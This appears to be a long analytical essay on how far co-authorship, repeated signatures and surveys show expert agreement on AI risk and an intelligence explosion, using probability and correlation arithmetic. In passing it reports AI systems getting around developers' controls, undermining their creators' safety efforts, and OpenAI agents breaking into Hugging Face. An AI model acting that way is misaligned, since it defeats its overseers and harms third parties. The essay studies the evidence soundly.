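Two of the September co-authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had been more optimistic about getting around this obstacle. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), they noted that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so an automated workforce might keep making them faster. In an endnote to the September paper, the co-authors explain that, in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they make the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. It is unclear who prompted the note, but the joint text is more cautious here than Eth and Davidson's earlier one.

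Researchers outside the author list have reached similarly uncertain conclusions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, discusses an earlier set of estimates. It calls the evidence for this kind of runaway growth "not conclusive" and says that models which count only labour will be too optimistic, but that developers should still prepare for the possibility.

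*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published a month after the September paper, tries to improve on a single *r*. Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, like Alan Chan, points out that the usual model treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher, so that some number of first-year students could replace the person who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates progress in taking over new research tasks from progress in making AI systems cheaper to run on tasks they can already do. An explosion needs high enough returns on both.

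His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose, and his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The data can settle little, since nearly half of the uncertainty in his result comes from the speed at which AI systems become more efficient, and existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

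### What the economists' names add here

The economists can vouch that the equation is standard, that the co-authors have described the estimates fairly and that the main caveats are there, which is useful for a reader who can't judge a growth model. The supplementary materials read as if someone with the right training worked on them. For example, the co-authors explain that their *r* counts only labour and should therefore be lower than in studies that count all research spending.

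But the economists' names are little evidence that *r* is above 1. The passage only reports the estimate, so an economist could honestly sign it while thinking the true value was 0.9. For anyone who has read the supplement, the likelihood ratio from their names is close to 1, because the economists have no better data on *r* than the reader does.

Korinek's co-authorship should count for more on the question of hard-to-automate tasks. He, Davidson and two others built the model that the co-authors rely on, in which sufficiently fast automation can set off an explosion even though some tasks remain difficult to automate. He presumably knows the model's weaknesses better than any reader. But the model covers hardware as well as software, and the co-authors call this evidence indirect.

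The people who know most about the estimates aren't co-authors. In the acknowledgements, Chan and colleagues thank Anson Ho, who co-wrote the source for *r*, and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the study of computing power. Their comments may have prevented more mistakes in this part of the paper than most of the co-authors did. Being thanked doesn't mean they agreed with the result, though, and Ho has written that the debate needs experiments because the existing data and models are flawed.

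One detail suggests the checking wasn't perfect. According to the September paper, Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting unique authors on published papers, but in their own article they describe the measure as the number of papers. The two measures would give the same *r* only if the number of papers per author stayed constant. The co-authors may have been describing the underlying data more precisely than the article does, and the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

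### The arithmetic of coverage

Covering every field can matter a great deal, because the probabilities of independent premises multiply. Take a conclusion that needs five such premises, each with a 70% chance of being true:

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

If a specialist approves each premise and this raises its probability to 90%, the conclusion does much better:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Each approval alone raised the conclusion's probability only a little, but together they made an unlikely conclusion fairly likely. This is the strongest argument for mixed teams, because five computer scientists who all approved the same premise would have raised the probability much less. Even if they made that premise certain, the conclusion's probability would be only 0.24, because the other four premises would be as uncertain as before.

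If specialists check four of the premises and nobody checks the fifth, the result is 0.9⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.46, and the team loses nearly a third of the gain. The loss could be larger, because people outside a field often don't know which of its claims are doubtful. If a specialist would have put the fifth premise at 30%, the conclusion falls to about 0.20, and the other four checks have achieved almost nothing. Computing power could be such a premise in the September argument. A reader confident about everything else, including *r* before the cut, could still doubt the explosion because of it.

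A specialist's approval also has to be quite informative to raise the probability of a premise from 70% to 90%. Moving the odds from 7 to 3 to 9 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With a ratio of 1.5, each premise rises only to 78%, and the conclusion to 28%. If the specialist has only skimmed the passage, the ratio is probably closer to 1.5.

The multiplication applies only to premises that the conclusion needs, and neither paper is a simple chain of such premises. The *Science* paper needs its forecast of very capable AI, but the dangers it lists are alternatives, and any of them could be bad enough to justify action. If there were three independent dangers, each with a 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Removing one because no author was competent to judge it would still leave 51%. An unchecked claim about pathogens therefore weakens the argument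 much less than an unchecked claim that everything else depends on.

Chan and colleagues could also reply that their argument doesn't need a probability as high as 59%. A 17% chance of the most consequential technological development in history might be reason enough for governments to prepare. This seems right for cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does. It is less convincing for an international agreement to slow AI progress, which would be expensive if the explosion never came. The case for expensive proposals depends heavily on whether the probability is nearer 17% or 59%, so it also matters whether a competent person checked each step.

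### Did the specialists shape the text?

This argument assumes that the specialists worked on the passages in their own fields. An eminent economist or historian may have only read the draft, liked it and agreed to be listed as an author. The paper would then appear to draw on more expertise than it did.

Neither the September paper nor the authors' own copy of the *Science* paper includes a contribution statement, which would show who contributed what. Researchers who help write a passage tend to suggest their own work for it, so the reference lists offer some weaker clues.

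On this test, Gillian Hadfield looks heavily involved in the *Science* paper. Bengio and colleagues cite six works she co-wrote, on subjects from reward signals to regulatory markets. They also cite two articles by Lan Xue on agile governance to support a sentence about avoiding outdated and inflexible laws. Ashwin Acharya co-wrote one of the two sources for the estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Bengio and colleagues cite nothing by Kahneman, Harari or Qiqi Gao.

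One of Hadfield's six, a paper on how AI developers should report risks to governments, is especially informative because it came out in April 2024, six months after the first public draft of the *Science* paper. Somebody therefore added it during the revisions. Hadfield is the only one of the *Science* paper's 25 authors who also co-wrote the April paper, so she was most likely still working on the *Science* text, or at least sending suggestions. The wording changes between drafts are less informative. Replacing "pause" with "halt" and adding bias to the research priorities both touch on law and policy, but a computer scientist could easily have asked for either.

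The September references show a similar spread:

| Co-author | Field | Own work in the references |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Davidson | AI forecasting | Five works, including two on intelligence explosions and the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Christoph Winter | Law | Two, on government use of AI and on AI systems that obey the law |
| Anton Korinek | Economics | Two, on automating research and on steering technological progress |
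| Hilary Greaves | Philosophy | One, on measuring the automation of AI research |
| Sam Manning | Economics | Only the *International AI Safety Report*, which has about a hundred authors |
| Samuel Hammond | Economics | None |

Greaves works on ethics, but she had already co-written a study with Alan Chan on how to measure the automation of AI research. The co-authors draw on that study in their proposals for company reporting, so she may have helped with those proposals, even though her job title doesn't suggest it.

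References are an imperfect guide to what each co-author contributed. A lead author can cite a famous co-author's work without consulting him, or to please him. A specialist can greatly improve a draft by crossing out a bad paragraph, which leaves no trace in the references. The more a team relies on its own members' research, the less its references count as an outside check.

Kahneman's contribution is the hardest to judge. After his death, his co-authors thanked him for "remarkable contributions to this paper", yet little of the text is recognisably his. The closest is a warning about "corner-cutting driven by competition and overconfidence", since he studied overconfidence. Harari has written a lot about the stories that hold societies together, and the paper includes a line about AI weakening "our shared understanding of reality". The two men may have written these lines, but any well-read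 computer scientist could have done so. Until someone who took part in the writing says more, it is safer to treat Hadfield's name as support for the passages on law and regulation, and Kahneman's and Harari's as support for the general message.

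## How much agreement counts when authors share sources and training

Nineteen of the 25 *Science* authors work in computing, and most of them are qualified to judge the same few claims. If one of them believes that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended, that is some evidence for the claim. How much more evidence is it if the other 18 agree?

### Condorcet's jury

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for counting heads in 1785. Suppose that each member of a jury has a probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, that *p* is above one half, and that the jurors judge independently. For an odd number of jurors *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

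$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and it approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Independence here means that, whatever the right answer is, one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If 24 jurors copy the foreman, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Milder dependence also limits a jury's accuracy. Suppose all the jurors rely on one laboratory report that has a 20% chance of being wrong in a way that would fool most of them. Then even a jury of a million can't be right much more than 80% of the time.

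AI researchers read the same papers, test models from the same few companies, and often trained in the same departments. Co-authors also talk to one another and edit the same text, so we can't learn much about them directly from Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that people judge independently.

### Does a follower add anything?

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out what a second expert adds when the two aren't independent. Suppose a reader learns that expert *X* believes a claim *H*, and then that expert *Y* believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs is

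$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The second fraction measures what *Y*'s agreement adds. If *Y* believes whatever *X* believes, both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and her agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if she agrees with *X* only 80% of the time, as long as she is just as likely to agree when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right.

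Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replied that non-independent experts can add evidence, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers often choose whom to follow. A researcher who repeats everything Hinton says about AI may have chosen him after comparing his record with those of ten others. Her choice is then evidence of his reliability that a reader may not have had before. Jennifer Lackey similarly argues that an expert who depends on another can still add evidence if she monitors how reliable that person is and watches for reasons to doubt him.

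Goldman's position was less strict than the guru example suggests. He counted *Y* as partly independent if she listened to *X*'s reasons and thought critically about them. So the dispute matters most for people who defer without checking the argument, and all three philosophers can accept that a critical reader's agreement adds some evidence.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much agreement counts. *X* has a 60% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. *Y* decides whether to endorse the claim after hearing that *X* has. Before learning of either endorsement, the reader thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true.

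| How *Y* decides | *Y* endorses if the claim is true | *Y* endorses if it is false | Ratio for both | Reader moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies *X* | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Usually agrees, without checking | 80% | 80% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Checks *X*'s argument | 90% | 70% | 2.6 | 39% |
| Judges independently | 60% | 30% | 4.0 | 50% |

A co-author who read the draft carefully belongs in the third row. She might have caught some mistakes, but because she started from someone else's argument, she was more likely to accept it than if she had studied the question alone.

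In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller thinks Goldman's test undervalues discussion. People who argue with one another usually reach a better conclusion than any of them would alone, even though the discussion makes their beliefs dependent on one another's. They can also divide the work.

Discussion among co-authors seems to improve their judgement, but it doesn't make the number of names more informative. Twenty-five people who argue about a draft for six months may produce one very good judgement, which a reader should trust more than a typical member's first opinion, but it is still closer to one judgement than to 25 independent ones. If the discussion went wrong, perhaps because the most famous participant was confidently mistaken, it probably misled most of them.

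### How many independent judgements is a team worth?

Statisticians have a formula for the cases between copying and full independence. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI, and that all of them are equally accurate. The effective number of judgements is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^{2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_{ij}}$$

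where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors of experts *i* and *j*, and each person's correlation with themselves is 1.

If each estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of *k* independent estimates has a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. The average of *n* correlated estimates has a variance of $\sigma^2/n^2$ times the sum of all entries in their correlation matrix. Setting these variances equal and solving for *k* gives the formula for the effective number of independent estimates.

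This example assumes that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a field and 0.1 between fields. A team with the same mix of fields as the *Science* paper's has 19 people from one field and one from each of six others. The 25 self-correlations add 25 to the sum of correlations. The 19 × 18 = 342 ordered pairs of different people within the large field add 171, and the other 258 pairs add 25.8. The effective number is therefore 625/221.8, or about 2.8.

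The last column of the next table raises the correlation between fields to 0.4, which might be realistic if the economists and philosophers learned about AI risk from the same papers as the computer scientists.

| 25 authors | Effective number, 0.1 between fields | Effective number, 0.4 between fields |
|---|---|---|
| All from one field | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 19 from one field, six from six others | 2.8 | 2.1 |
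| Five from each of five fields | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| One from each of 25 fields | 7.4 | 2.4 |

With the lower correlation, spreading the authors evenly over five fields makes them worth more than twice as much as a team from one field, but with the higher one it hardly helps. An economist who independently studied how industries automate would add much more to a team of computer scientists than one who had mostly read the computer scientists' own papers on AI risk.

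All these correlations are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured how often experts on AI risk make the same mistakes. That would be hard to measure, since most of the predicted events haven't happened.

After the first few, more names from the same field add almost no evidence. If experts' judgements have a correlation of 0.5, two experts are worth 1.33 independent judgements, five are worth 1.67, 25 are worth 1.92 and 100 are worth 1.98, and the total stays below 2 however many are added.

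Adding names can make agreement weaker evidence. Adding a twentieth computer scientist to the team of 19 computer scientists and six others would lower its effective number slightly, from 2.82 to 2.78, while adding someone from an eighth field would raise it to 2.97. Removing 18 of the 19 computer scientists would leave seven people from seven fields, with an effective number of 4.4. This happens because a simple average gives every name the same weight, so the largest field dominates it.

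A reader can avoid this by giving less weight to each member of a field with many authors. With the best possible weights, the original 25 count as about 4.7 judgements, but the six outsiders then carry roughly three-quarters of the total weight. That would be reasonable if a historian and a psychologist could judge the risk of losing control of AI as accurately as Hinton, as the formula assumes. They probably can't on a technical question, so 4.7 is too high.

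If each independent signature had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 25 of them with no refusals would have a combined ratio of about 25,000. Counting the 25 signatures as 2.8 independent judgements gives 1.5 to the power of 2.8, or about 3, which would raise a reader's probability from 20% to 44%. The conversion is rough, because a signature isn't a numerical estimate, and it doesn't allow for any refusals that the organisers didn't report.

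The formula also applies only when everyone is judging the same thing, so it measures their agreement, not how much of the argument their expertise covers. A team with an effective number of 2 could still have a good specialist on every step.

### The same names on several documents

Dependence also means that counting documents can mislead. Many of the same people are named on a paper in *Science*, four IDAIS statements, two Singapore agendas and a paper on automated AI research, so these eight documents do not show eight separate groups of experts agreeing. I found the overlap by comparing their lists of names with the author list of Bengio and colleagues. The IDAIS names are from IDAIS (2025).

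| Group | People | Also *Science* authors | Also signed an IDAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 6 | – |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 8 | – |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 6 | – |
| Singapore planning committee, 2025 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 8 | – |
| Singapore steering committee, 2026 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| September 2026 co-authors | 22 | 7 | 3 |

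Seven members of the 2026 steering committee also co-wrote the *Science* paper: Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Russell, Song, Lan Xue, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Seven *Science* authors returned for the September 2026 paper: Bengio, Hinton, Song, Jeff Clune, Sheila McIlraith, Philip Torr and Sören Mindermann.

The four IDAIS statements have 106 signatures from only 58 people. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Hadfield, Russell, Yao, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum and Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI. Adding the *Science* authors, the 2026 steering committee and the September co-authors brings the totals to 167 names and 94 people.

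People with smaller roles overlap less. Only about 19 of the 94 ordinary contributors to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* appear anywhere in the 2025 lists, and nine had signed an IDAIS statement. So the Singapore organisers consulted many new people in the second year. But most of the overlap is among the committee and the lead writers, who had more control over the text than a typical participant did.

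The documents also share writers. Mindermann coordinated the writing of both Singapore documents and is listed as the last author on both argued papers and on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Six of the 22 September co-authors, including Bengio and Mindermann, are authors on that report, as is Stephen Casper, who helped write both Singapore documents.

A repeated signature is some evidence. Much had changed between May 2024 and September 2026, and a researcher who had come to think the early warnings were wrong could have declined to sign a new one. But people rarely reverse a position they have taken in public, so their agreement is about as predictable as that of an organiser's allies. With the same invented probabilities of 95% and 90%, each repeated signature has a ratio of about 1.06. Even if the seven repeated signatures were independent, their combined ratio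 would be about 1.5, which a single new signature could match. The 15 co-authors in September 2026 who hadn't worked on the *Science* paper should therefore interest a reader more than the seven who had.

### The same sources

The later documents also draw on the earlier ones. Both Tegmark and colleagues and Casper and Mindermann relied on the International AI Safety Report.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) warns that losing control of AI could lead at the extreme to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Bengio and colleagues had used exactly the same words in *Science*. The 2026 paper cites two references for the claim, the *Science* paper and the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Hinton and Mindermann co-authored all three.

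The co-authors had good reason to cite earlier work instead of repeating the whole argument. But a reader already persuaded by the *Science* paper shouldn't become more confident about extinction because a later paper cites it. If the International AI Safety Report had misjudged a risk, both Singapore documents and the September paper could have repeated the mistake. An official who didn't follow the references would then see four documents agreeing.

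The later texts do contain some evidence that is new regardless of who signed them. The September paper describes OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which nobody could have cited in 2024.

### When is knowledge the best explanation?

Miller argues that readers should infer knowledge from a group's agreement only when knowledge explains the agreement better than the alternatives do. The members may have been lucky, they may share a bias, or the available evidence may have misled them all. They may also have agreed for some other purpose, as Beatty's radiation scientists did.

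Miller thinks this is likely when the members share standards, when varied lines of evidence seem to point the same way, and when the group is socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. He is interested in very wide agreement across a scientific community, a subject he returned to in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024). A paper's co-authors are a much smaller group, but his conditions are still useful for judging them.

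Shared standards matter because people can sign the same sentence and mean different things. Miller's example is the consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, whose drafters left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. He allows some disagreement. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same mathematics, so it is clear what they agree on.

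The September co-authors come closest to this standard when they discuss diminishing returns. An economist who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can still agree that, in their model, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. The definitions in the Singapore documents help in a similar way.

The IDAIS statements are weaker evidence of agreement because their signatories may understand "AI safety" differently. IDAIS publishes the statements in English and Chinese, and the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. A signatory in Beijing might take the term to include protection against foreign hackers, while a signatory in Berkeley might not. They may have cleared this up when they met, but readers who weren't there don't know whether they did.

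Some claims have more varied evidence than others. Theoretical arguments, laboratory experiments and now real incidents that outsiders have investigated all support the claim that AI systems can get around their developers' controls. The signatories in Shanghai also pointed to several examples of systems undermining their creators' safety efforts. Theorists, experimenters and incident investigators make different kinds of mistakes, so it would be surprising if they were all wrong in the same direction.

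The case for an intelligence explosion also draws on company reports, measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, historical estimates and an economic model, but a small group of people produced much of this evidence. Anson Ho or Parker Whitfill co-wrote at least eight of the works in the September paper's reference list, including the main sources on diminishing returns, computing power and the supply of data. The model for hard-to-automate tasks is partly the co-authors' own work. These researchers may be the best people to study the question, and their results don't all favour an explosion. But if they share a mistaken assumption about how to measure AI progress, it could affect the paper's assessment of several of the obstacles at once.

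The case for social diversity is less straightforward than it looks. Miller discusses the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's comparison of a diverse consensus to a controlled experiment. If the people who agree share no ideology, employer or interest, those things can't explain their agreement, and knowledge becomes a better explanation. On this view, agreement is much stronger evidence because the Singapore lists include company employees, officials, professors and campaigners.

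Solomon, the critic of medical consensus conferences, argued that different biases can lead different groups to the same conclusion. This is a serious possibility with AI, because companies, professors, officials and campaigners could each have an interest in saying that AI safety deserves more attention.

Tucker considered this sort of coincidence unlikely, but how unlikely it is depends on the strength of the biases. If each of the four groups had an independent 50% chance of being drawn to a false claim by its own interests, all four would endorse it only about 6% of the time. At 90% each, they would all endorse it about 66% of the time. The higher figure seems closer for a vague claim like "AI safety research needs more money", which nearly everyone involved has a reason to like. The lower figure is more plausible for a claim that would leave some of them with less money or influence,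 so agreement among the same groups on that claim is much better evidence.

Under Miller's conditions, then, the signers' agreement is stronger evidence that developers can't yet reliably control advanced AI systems than that an intelligence explosion may be near. It gives little support to requests for funding that benefit everyone who signed.

### Chinese and Western signatories

Many signatories of the IDAIS statements work for Chinese institutions or, like the diplomat Fu Ying, made their careers in the Chinese state, a kind of diversity that the September 2026 paper mostly lacks. They were 4 of the 19 signatories at Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. They include the head of Zhipu AI, a co-founder of StepFun and the head of research at ByteDance, and all three companies develop AI.

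When Chinese and Western experts sign the same statement, some simple explanations of their agreement become unlikely. Chinese scientists and executives would have little reason to help American companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win favourable regulation from Washington. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, would presumably not have signed if talk of AI risk were a Western plot to slow China down. The two groups have different governments, funders and customers, and each has some reason to suspect the other's motives.

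But the signatories' professional backgrounds overlap more than their nationalities suggest. Yao earned his doctorates in the United States and taught at American universities for decades before he moved to Tsinghua. Zhang and Xue also have American doctorates, and Zhang worked for Microsoft for many years. Chinese and Western AI researchers publish at the same conferences and train similar models on similar chips, so both groups could easily make the same mistake about how such models will develop. The leading signatories have also spent several meetings persuading one another.

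Even on generous assumptions, experts from two countries can't supply many independent judgements. If 24 experts from one field have judgements that correlate at 0.5 within each country, they are worth 1.9 independent judgements when all of them come from the same country. When 12 come from each of two countries, they are worth 2.4 if the correlation between countries is 0.3, and 3.1 if it is 0.1.

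Politics makes the signatures harder to interpret. A Chinese scientist at a state institution may have difficulty signing a statement that contradicts official policy, so the list of signatories may partly reflect what the Chinese government will tolerate. Western signatories don't need their governments' approval in the same way, but they may accept a sentence they find doubtful to keep the Chinese scientists involved. In both cases, people would be signing for diplomatic reasons, and Miller would say that their agreement isn't based on knowledge.

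Diplomatic motives for signing weaken the evidence less when the claim is that China and the West should cooperate on AI safety. When people from rival countries sign a statement saying so, they make it a little more likely that such cooperation is possible, whatever their reasons. National diversity is much weaker evidence for a technical claim, such as how soon AI systems will surpass people. Stronger evidence would be Chinese researchers reaching the same conclusion from their own experiments before they had met any of the Western signatories.

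## Whether experts outside the author lists agree

Finding out what experts outside the author lists think requires surveying people who weren't chosen for their opinions and reporting how many didn't respond. Researchers have run several such surveys since 2016, though they have asked more about risks and timelines than about the policies the joint documents propose.

### What AI researchers think of the risk

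AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has run one such survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

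In the most quoted question, respondents estimate how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, when the mean was 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

So the co-authors who warn of extinction are not a fringe. But the answers vary very widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". If the respondents are typical of everyone AI Impacts invited, about 5,000 of those researchers think the risk is at least 25%, and about as many think it is at most 1%. Organisers could recruit 200 separate teams of 25 from either group, and each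 team could honestly publish a paper saying that its members agreed.

The survey's respondents may not be typical. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions in an earlier round and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took a "doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

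A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't. The true share *s* would then satisfy

$$\frac{2s}{2s + (1 - s)} = 0.51$$

which gives about 34%. If the sceptics were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 68%. Neither figure makes the worry rare, but "half of AI researchers" could easily be a third or two-thirds. The survey's leader writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. A 10% response rate is still a lot more informative than an unknown one, which is what the joint documents have.

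Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people have to attend in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose mean estimate was 50.5% before the event began. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend an event about AI risk, and the scientists who fly to IDAIS meetings have made a similar choice.

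The survey has two other weaknesses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used. Some of these researchers know things about current systems that professors don't. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the incidents that made AI risk front-page news in 2026.

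The survey respondents also don't seem to have settled opinions. They gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the organisers asked instead about the automation of every occupation, respondents gave 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be 56 years apart. People who answer this way have probably not thought about the question for long, whereas most people who co-wrote the joint documents have thought about it for years. The survey shows what the field believes, but on a hard technical question a reader could reasonably give a careful co-author more weight than a typical respondent.

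### Why surveys seem to contradict each other

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers no. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern in free-text answers, and it wasn't among the ten most common concerns.

This doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts result. A smoker can think there is a 10% chance that smoking will kill them and still name rent as their biggest worry. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a probability question measures what people say once someone has raised the subject. Dietterich's complaint applies only to the probability question. The 3% figure is a fair objection to a journalist who claims that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but the joint documents don't claim that.

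AI Impacts' respondents also worried more about some other risks than about powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the main danger in the *Science* paper. 83% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI would help spread false information over the next thirty years, and 77% had that level of concern about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for systems with badly set goals.

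The same number can also mean very different things. "10%" has become a popular figure for AI risk, and at least four versions of it are in circulation:

- AI Impacts' median respondent gave 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline.
- Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, in one of a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research.
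- More than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave 10% for over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, if nobody adds more safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports both this figure and Hinton's.

The last event is far milder than the others, since a single bad cyberattack or market crash could cost $100 billion. An official who heard all four might think that hundreds of experts had independently reached the same estimate.

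To its credit, Palisade told viewers that it had found its twelve interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say had been more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. None of the joint documents includes a similar note.

Two smaller surveys from 2025 asked about attitudes rather than probabilities. For one of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, who later led the interviews on automating AI research, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas.

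This may mean that sceptics would worry more if they read the literature, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read it. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations. He also found that respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control.

AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Among respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and 70% opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control AGI. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers a related question, and 52% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's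 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but their samples and wording differ too much to be sure.

The Cybernews poll was tiny, but it came out after the September 2026 paper and covered the same subject. Of the researchers polled, 26% thought AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, and another 21% expected this within two years. In the same poll, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that such systems would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

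Almost 40% of the 103 respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together. Even if the sample is random, the margin of error around 40% is nearly ten points either way, so the result could be consistent with almost no change since 2024, when 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress.

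### Economists and other outsiders

Economists, lawyers and philosophers appear on the author lists partly to represent their fields, so it would help to know what others in those fields think. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample from any of these fields the AI Impacts question. Polls of economists usually cover growth, wages and jobs.

The closest evidence on this comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. The institute asks them for specific forecasts and checks the answers as events unfold. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. They also found that the variation in the forecasts came in roughly equal parts from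 disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts wouldn't be very sure about the future even if they all agreed.

In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The report used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring an AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel seems to expect much slower progress than the September co-authors, who consider full automation of AI research possible within a few years. The two views are compatible, because an AI could take over AI research long before it could outperform nearly all lawyers and accountants, but probably few people hold both. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress, judging by recent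 benchmark results.

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring the institute also asked the panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill us all was "probably not", though it considered the odds still worryingly high.

### Which claims have a majority behind them

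The table compares claims and proposals in the joint documents with the nearest survey result. The figures come from AI Impacts' December 2024 round unless the table gives another source.

| Claim or proposal | Nearest survey result | Support among AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety needs more research | 72% want more or much more | Clear majority |
| AI could give dangerous groups tools such as engineered viruses | About 70% substantially or extremely concerned | Clear majority |
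| Extinction or lasting disempowerment is a serious possibility | 51% give it at least a 10% chance | Bare majority |
| Powerful AI may pursue goals nobody intended | 46% substantially or extremely concerned | Just under half |
| AI progress should be slower | 34% prefer slower, 29% the current pace, 34% faster | Divided |
| Automating research could make progress explosive | In 2023, about half gave the argument at least an even chance | Divided |
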